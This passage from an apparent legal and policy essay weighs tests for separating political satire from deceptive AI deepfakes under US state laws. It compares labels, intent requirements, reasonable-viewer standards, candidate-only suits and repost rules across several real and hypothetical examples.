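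It is uncertain how these effects combine in a real feed. Spearing and colleagues showed each participant only one deepfake, so their experiments can't show how a warning on one video affects what viewers believe about the next. Much of the evidence for the implied truth effect comes from written news or still images.

If the effect extends to deepfake videos, labels that depend on honest disclosure, as Meta's mostly do, could make unlabelled hoaxes more convincing. A full parody exemption like New York's might create a similar problem for satirists, because viewers who are used to seeing labels on political deepfakes may be more likely to mistake an unlabelled parody for a genuine recording.

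## Which test best separates satire from deception

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to punish an obvious joke. People disagree about believable fakes, and about whether it is worse to silence a satirist or to let a deceiver go unpunished.

### The argument for broad protection

Supporters of broad protection rely on three premises. Politicians are often the targets of satire, so voters should not trust them to write rules about it. Vague rules deter people from speaking. Existing law and public corrections already deal with serious harm. If all three are true, the law should leave satire alone even when some viewers believe it.

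The first premise comes from Jacob Mchangama, who leads the think tank The Future of Free Speech. Fernandez quotes his warning that deepfake laws "can easily become tools to protect those in power". Gavin Newsom's promise to outlaw a video that mocked his own party's candidate makes this concern credible. But powerful people also make deepfakes. In March 2026 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee posted an AI-generated video of James Talarico, a Democrat running for the US Senate in Texas. A broad exemption would protect party committees as well as bloggers. This weakens Mchangama's point but does not refute it, because officials would still decide whom to prosecute.

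Coleman (2025), a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, told Vermont's legislators that their deepfake bill was vague and "ripe for abuse". That version covered anyone who "should have known" that a clip was deceptive, so people could have broken the law without realising it. But legislators can fix vague wording without exempting all satire. Vermont's final act covers only people who know the media is deceptive. An undefined exemption can also be vague, as the disagreement over Montana's leaflets showed.

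Stewart and Littau (2026) defend the third premise in *The Right to Lie with AI?*, arguing that existing laws against impersonating officials would cover the Biden robocalls and that journalists and political opponents quickly exposed the best-known political fakes. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, adds that a state can publish corrections, keep a database of fakes and teach people to recognise them without making satire a crime. FIRE and TechFreedom go further in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), which opposes California's AB 2655. They say there is no evidence that deepfakes have meaningfully affected American elections.

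This evidence is limited because the best-known fakes are the ones somebody caught, and we can learn little from them about a fake of a local candidate that no journalist checked. FIRE and TechFreedom also rely mostly on articles from 2023 and 2024, when deepfakes were less convincing. Their point still matters in court, where the state has to prove that a restriction is necessary.

### The argument against a broad exemption

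Opponents of a broad exemption argue that anyone could escape the law by adding a word such as "parody", that corrections come too late, and that defamation suits are too slow to help. They conclude that claiming parody should not be enough to protect a believable fake.

*Just Joking!*, a report by Henry Ajder and Joshua Glick for the human rights group WITNESS, found that some people use comedy "as both a sword and a shield", attacking others while trying to avoid blame. According to a summary by TSPA, a professional association for online safety workers, the report analysed more than seventy deepfakes and concluded that makers increasingly offer satire as an excuse after a video has caused harm.

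The examples show that some people falsely label deception as satire, but not how common this is. A court can reject such claims, because a satire exemption does not have to cover everything labeled satire. This misuse is therefore a much stronger argument against a rule that accepts any label than against one that requires a judge to examine the work.

EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* explains why corrections may fail. A false claim to a medal, like the one in *United States v. Alvarez*, can be checked against a list of recipients, but no list records everything a politician has said. The brief also cites a study of Twitter in which false stories were 70% more likely than true ones to be retweeted and reached their first 1,500 people six times faster. Recommendation algorithms may also never show the correction to people who saw the fake.

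FIRE and TechFreedom answer that corrections can spread through the same fast networks, and that people now expose deepfakes quickly because they are more aware of them. The Twitter study also covered false news in general, not deepfakes or satire. Both sides rely on Justice Louis Brandeis's statement in *Whitney v. California* (1927) that the remedy for false speech is more speech "if there be time". Calvert emphasises that more speech is the remedy, while EPIC emphasises that it works only if there is time. EPIC's argument is strongest for fakes that appear in the last days before a vote and weaker for earlier ones.

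Stewart and Littau give the best support for the premise about defamation, although they oppose most deepfake laws. They explain that courts have allowed orders against libellous speech only after a final judgment, which could easily come after the election. But they also raise the best objection, which is that a complaint filed under a deepfake law within 30 or even 60 days of a vote is unlikely to get a meaningful answer in time, and the accused may suffer from an unfounded complaint in the meantime. The slow decisions in Montana and Colorado support this objection. A new law would therefore help only if it came with a faster procedure.

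EPIC also argued that much of what AB 2839 covered resembled conduct the law already forbids, such as impersonating an official or using someone's likeness for one's own advantage. It cited a 1941 case in which an Oregon court held a business liable for signing a man's name to a letter urging a veto. The case is a good analogy for a fake endorsement but a poor one for parody, since a parodist usually wants the audience to realise that the target never said the words. EPIC took no position on whether California could apply its law to the satirists who had sued.

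### Five tests applied to four examples

The table applies five tests to the same four examples. The first example is the Harris video as Christopher Kohls posted it, with "PARODY" in the title. The second is the pair of unlabelled Montana leaflets that added pride flags to photographs of two Republican candidates.

The third example is invented. Two days before an election, somebody posts a realistic video of a candidate confessing to taking a bribe, with the word "parody" in tiny grey letters in one corner.

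The fourth case is a hypothetical in which an officeholder uses an official account to post an absurd AI video during a campaign, without a label. An apparently unaffiliated account made a similar video, which showed Donald Trump and other leaders celebrating at a glitzy resort in Gaza, and Trump later shared it, according to Reason Foundation's *Vermont attempts to regulate political AI deepfakes*. It was unclear whether the maker was mocking Trump's plans for Gaza or endorsing them.

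A good test would leave the Harris video and the resort video alone but restrict the confession. The leaflets are harder to judge because they criticised real votes, but at least a few people believed the pictures. A law could reasonably require the sender to disclose the alteration, but a severe penalty would be unreasonable. In the table, "restricted" means the speaker could face a penalty or have to add a label.

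| Test | Harris video, as Kohls posted it | Montana flag leaflets | Fake confession with a tiny label | Absurd video from an official account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a reasonable viewer believe it happened? | Probably allowed | Probably restricted | Restricted | Allowed |
| Does it have a label? | Allowed | Restricted | Allowed: wrongly excuses deception | Restricted: wrongly punishes an obvious fiction |
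| Is the satire evident to the actual audience? | Allowed if the audience notices the title | Probably restricted | Restricted | Possibly restricted: may wrongly punish satire |
| Did the maker know it was false and intend people to believe it? | Allowed | Allowed if the maker's stated purpose is true | Restricted if someone can prove the intent | Allowed |
| Does it cause a listed harm, such as misleading people about how to vote? | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed: wrongly excuses deception | Allowed |

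The label test is the easiest to apply but the least accurate, because a deceiver can meet it with a label that nobody will notice. Public Citizen's Robert Weissman complained in *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections* that the Talarico video's "AI generated" watermark was "all but invisible". Legislators could require a bigger label, but that would bring them closer to California's rule, which Judge Mendez found would often call for a label that filled the screen.

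A law that bans only deepfakes that cause listed harms can protect almost all satire, but it also misses most deception. A fake confession might ruin a candidate without giving anyone a false polling date. Legislators could add "damage to a candidate's reputation" to the list, but the law would then cover a great deal of satire. Even a short list needs a condition about whether viewers would believe the deepfake. Otherwise, a comedian's deepfake of an election official telling people to vote by shouting into a toaster would count as false voting instructions.

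The result of the audience test depends on who saw the work. Kohls's followers had good reason to expect a joke, but Elon Musk's audience did not see the title. The test also works poorly for the resort video, because viewers could see that it was absurd without knowing whether it was satire. The EU avoids this problem by treating evidently fictional works the same as evidently satirical ones. An essay published by the International Documentary Association argues that satire relies on a shared sense of what is real, and that AI-generated video is eroding that sense. If so, fewer people will recognize the satire in realistic work over time.

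The reasonable-viewer test does well on all four examples if the imagined viewer sees the whole post. But it can punish a sincere satirist whose imitation is too convincing. FIRE and TechFreedom also point out that a deepfake can show a candidate reading aloud something the candidate really wrote, and cite the Talarico video as an example. A reasonable viewer might wrongly believe the candidate recorded the reading, even though the words are accurate. A law could exclude such cases by requiring a false impression about something that matters to voters. Judges would then have to decide whether an invented tone of voice matters to voters. Weissman thought the Talarico video seemed designed to deceive.

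A test of knowledge and intent protects sincere satirists only if it requires that the maker intended people to believe the fake, because parodists also know that their work is fake. The main weakness is that this intent is hard to prove, so some deceivers would escape. The maker of the fake confession would say it was a joke, and the candidate would have to show otherwise from the tiny label, the timing and any messages about the plan.

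The best rule for imposing penalties combines the reasonable-viewer test with the intent test. A court would first ask whether a reasonable person who saw the post as published would believe the event happened. If so, whoever brought the case would also have to prove that the speaker wanted people to believe it. This would protect the Harris video and the resort video but still allow a penalty for the confession. It might excuse the Montana leaflets, because Dan Bartel said he meant to criticise voting records. That would be hard on Jennifer Carlson, who had to tell people she had never worn the pin, but it is better than letting the state punish everyone whose satire misleads a few voters.

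### Requiring proof of deception

Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* comes close to this combination. It requires that a deepfake appear real to a reasonable person, and that its maker intend either to damage a candidate's or party's reputation or to "otherwise deceive a voter". Montana's legislators used very similar wording. The word "or" is a problem because a satirist may want to damage a politician's reputation without deceiving anyone. According to Beller's *AI Election Deepfakes* (2025), Public Citizen would protect satire separately, but satirists would depend much less on that exemption if the model law required an intent to deceive in every case.

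A proposal in Utah has the same weakness. In *Prohibiting AI Election Interference*, Balderree (2026) suggests banning realistic AI fakes that are made without the depicted person's consent and are "intended to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election". Much political satire has that intent, and politicians seldom consent to ridicule. The ban would cover the 45 days before an election or nominating convention, compared with California's 120. Most states with time limits use 60 or 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details*. A shorter period partly answers FIRE and TechFreedom's objection that there is more time for corrections months before a vote, but Stewart and Littau doubt that courts will accept even short periods.

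Requiring proof of deceptive intent would answer the satirists' complaint that the law punishes people who never meant to fool anyone. If this requirement replaced language about predicted harm to a candidate, it would also reduce the vagueness that Judges Mendez and Park found in laws based on such harm. But it would not be enough by itself, because Mendez, of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, held that an intent to "deceive and manipulate" does not remove constitutional protection from a lie.

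A Texas case supports the same conclusion. Prosecutors charged John Morgan Stafford over text messages that appeared to come from a conservative campaign. In 2023 a state appeals court held that the rule against misrepresenting the source of campaign messages was unconstitutional, even though it required proof of the sender's state of mind. Stewart and Littau note that this rule is in the same statute as the state's deepfake ban, but the challenge did not concern that ban.

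Legislators would have a stronger case if their laws required proof of both deception and a specific harm. A law against false voting information, one of the alternatives Mendez suggested, would meet that standard if it also required deceptive intent. EPIC quotes a 2018 Supreme Court decision in which the justices had "no[] doubt" that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. A ban on knowingly deceptive voting instructions would therefore have a good chance in court. It would not cover the fake confession, so the candidate would have to respond publicly or sue for defamation.

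### Letting only the depicted person sue

Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, shared Mendez's concern that AB 2839 would encourage politically motivated cases by letting any viewer sue. Mendez's alternative was to let only an injured candidate sue. Stewart and Littau also think laws like Idaho's, which limit suits to candidates, would do better in court.

This change would answer the objection about hostile viewers, but the law would still single out speech by its subject. The change would not satisfy a judge who thought counter-speech could solve the problem, or address Park's concern about one-sided enforcement. It would also leave nobody able to sue over a deepfake of a voting machine, so election officials would still need power to act against false information about voting.

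Wilson and Woynerowski recommend two Arizona laws in *Don't California My Arizona*. The first requires a disclosure on deceptive deepfakes of candidates within 90 days of an election, exempts satire, and sets penalties of only $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that. The second lets a candidate sue over a digital impersonation. The main remedy is a court declaration that the impersonation is fake, not damages, and a judge must rule on an emergency request within two business days.

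The declaration is the best part of this model. It gives voters an authoritative correction while leaving the video available, so it largely avoids the objection to court orders that suppress speech before a full hearing. A fast ruling would also help the candidate in the fake confession. But two days is little time for a satirist to find a lawyer and explain the joke, so the judge should decide only whether the depicted event took place. Wilson and Woynerowski say the Arizona laws satisfy the First Amendment, but they cite no ruling that upholds them.

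### Requiring a short label

Stewart and Littau think labelling duties are the most likely to survive in court. An AI label does not reveal who made or paid for a message, so requiring one should discourage fewer people from speaking than requiring them to name donors. Burniston (2025) recommends requiring labels on deepfakes in political advertisements and argues that such rules can be content-neutral, in which case courts would normally apply a less demanding constitutional test. It is doubtful that these rules are content-neutral, because they apply to advertisements based on their political subject.

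Requiring a short label beside all realistic election fakes would answer Mendez's narrower objections but not his broader claim that any mandatory disclaimer ruins satire. Legislators could reduce the risk of losing on that point by exempting works that are plainly satirical as originally posted and requiring only the words "altered with AI" on the rest.

Lawmakers could also limit the duty to label to campaigns and political committees. California's AB 2355 requires a disclaimer on AI-generated advertisements from committees but not on videos by private individuals. In the 2026 race for mayor of Los Angeles, supporters of Spencer Pratt made viral AI videos showing him as a Jedi and as Batman. Wilson and Woynerowski explain that the law did not apply because the campaign had not made the videos. This limit spares amateur satirists, but it also lets a campaign's supporters post serious fakes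 without a label.

A labelling duty does little to stop determined deceivers, because they will ignore it. Stewart and Littau describe a worse possibility, first raised by Alexandra Tushman, in which a hoaxer labels the genuine video as manipulated and posts the fake without a label. Labels are therefore a reasonable way to inform voters about material from people who obey the law, but they cannot replace a penalty for deliberate deception.

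### Making duties follow reposts

A label beside a video may disappear when somebody reposts the file. A narrow rule could forbid people who know a clip is fake from removing its label or presenting it as real in order to deceive. Beller's proposal for Public Citizen would cover only people who knowingly circulate a deepfake. The narrow rule would apply to someone who cropped the word "parody" out of the Harris video and wrote "Finally, the truth", but not to someone who found an unlabelled copy and believed it.

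Limiting liability to knowing deception would partly answer Mendez's concern about lawsuits against people who merely republish a file. Section 230 could still be an obstacle, since it protects users as well as platforms when they pass on other people's material. A rule against removing labels or adding false captions would have a better chance of surviving than a general ban on reposting, because reposters would be liable for their own acts. It would also compel less speech than a duty to add a label.

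Platforms could help by keeping labels attached to files, but a state law requiring this would face the Section 230 objection that succeeded against AB 2655. Stewart and Littau prefer watermarks that AI companies build into their products and that platforms can read automatically. The AI Labeling Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would have required AI tools to add a disclosure that later users could not easily remove, as far as the technology allowed. Such a disclosure would inform more people than Kohls's title did, but it would show only that AI was used, not that the content was a joke. A screenshot may also remove some watermarks, and viewers who have learned to rely on them may then trust the unmarked copy more.
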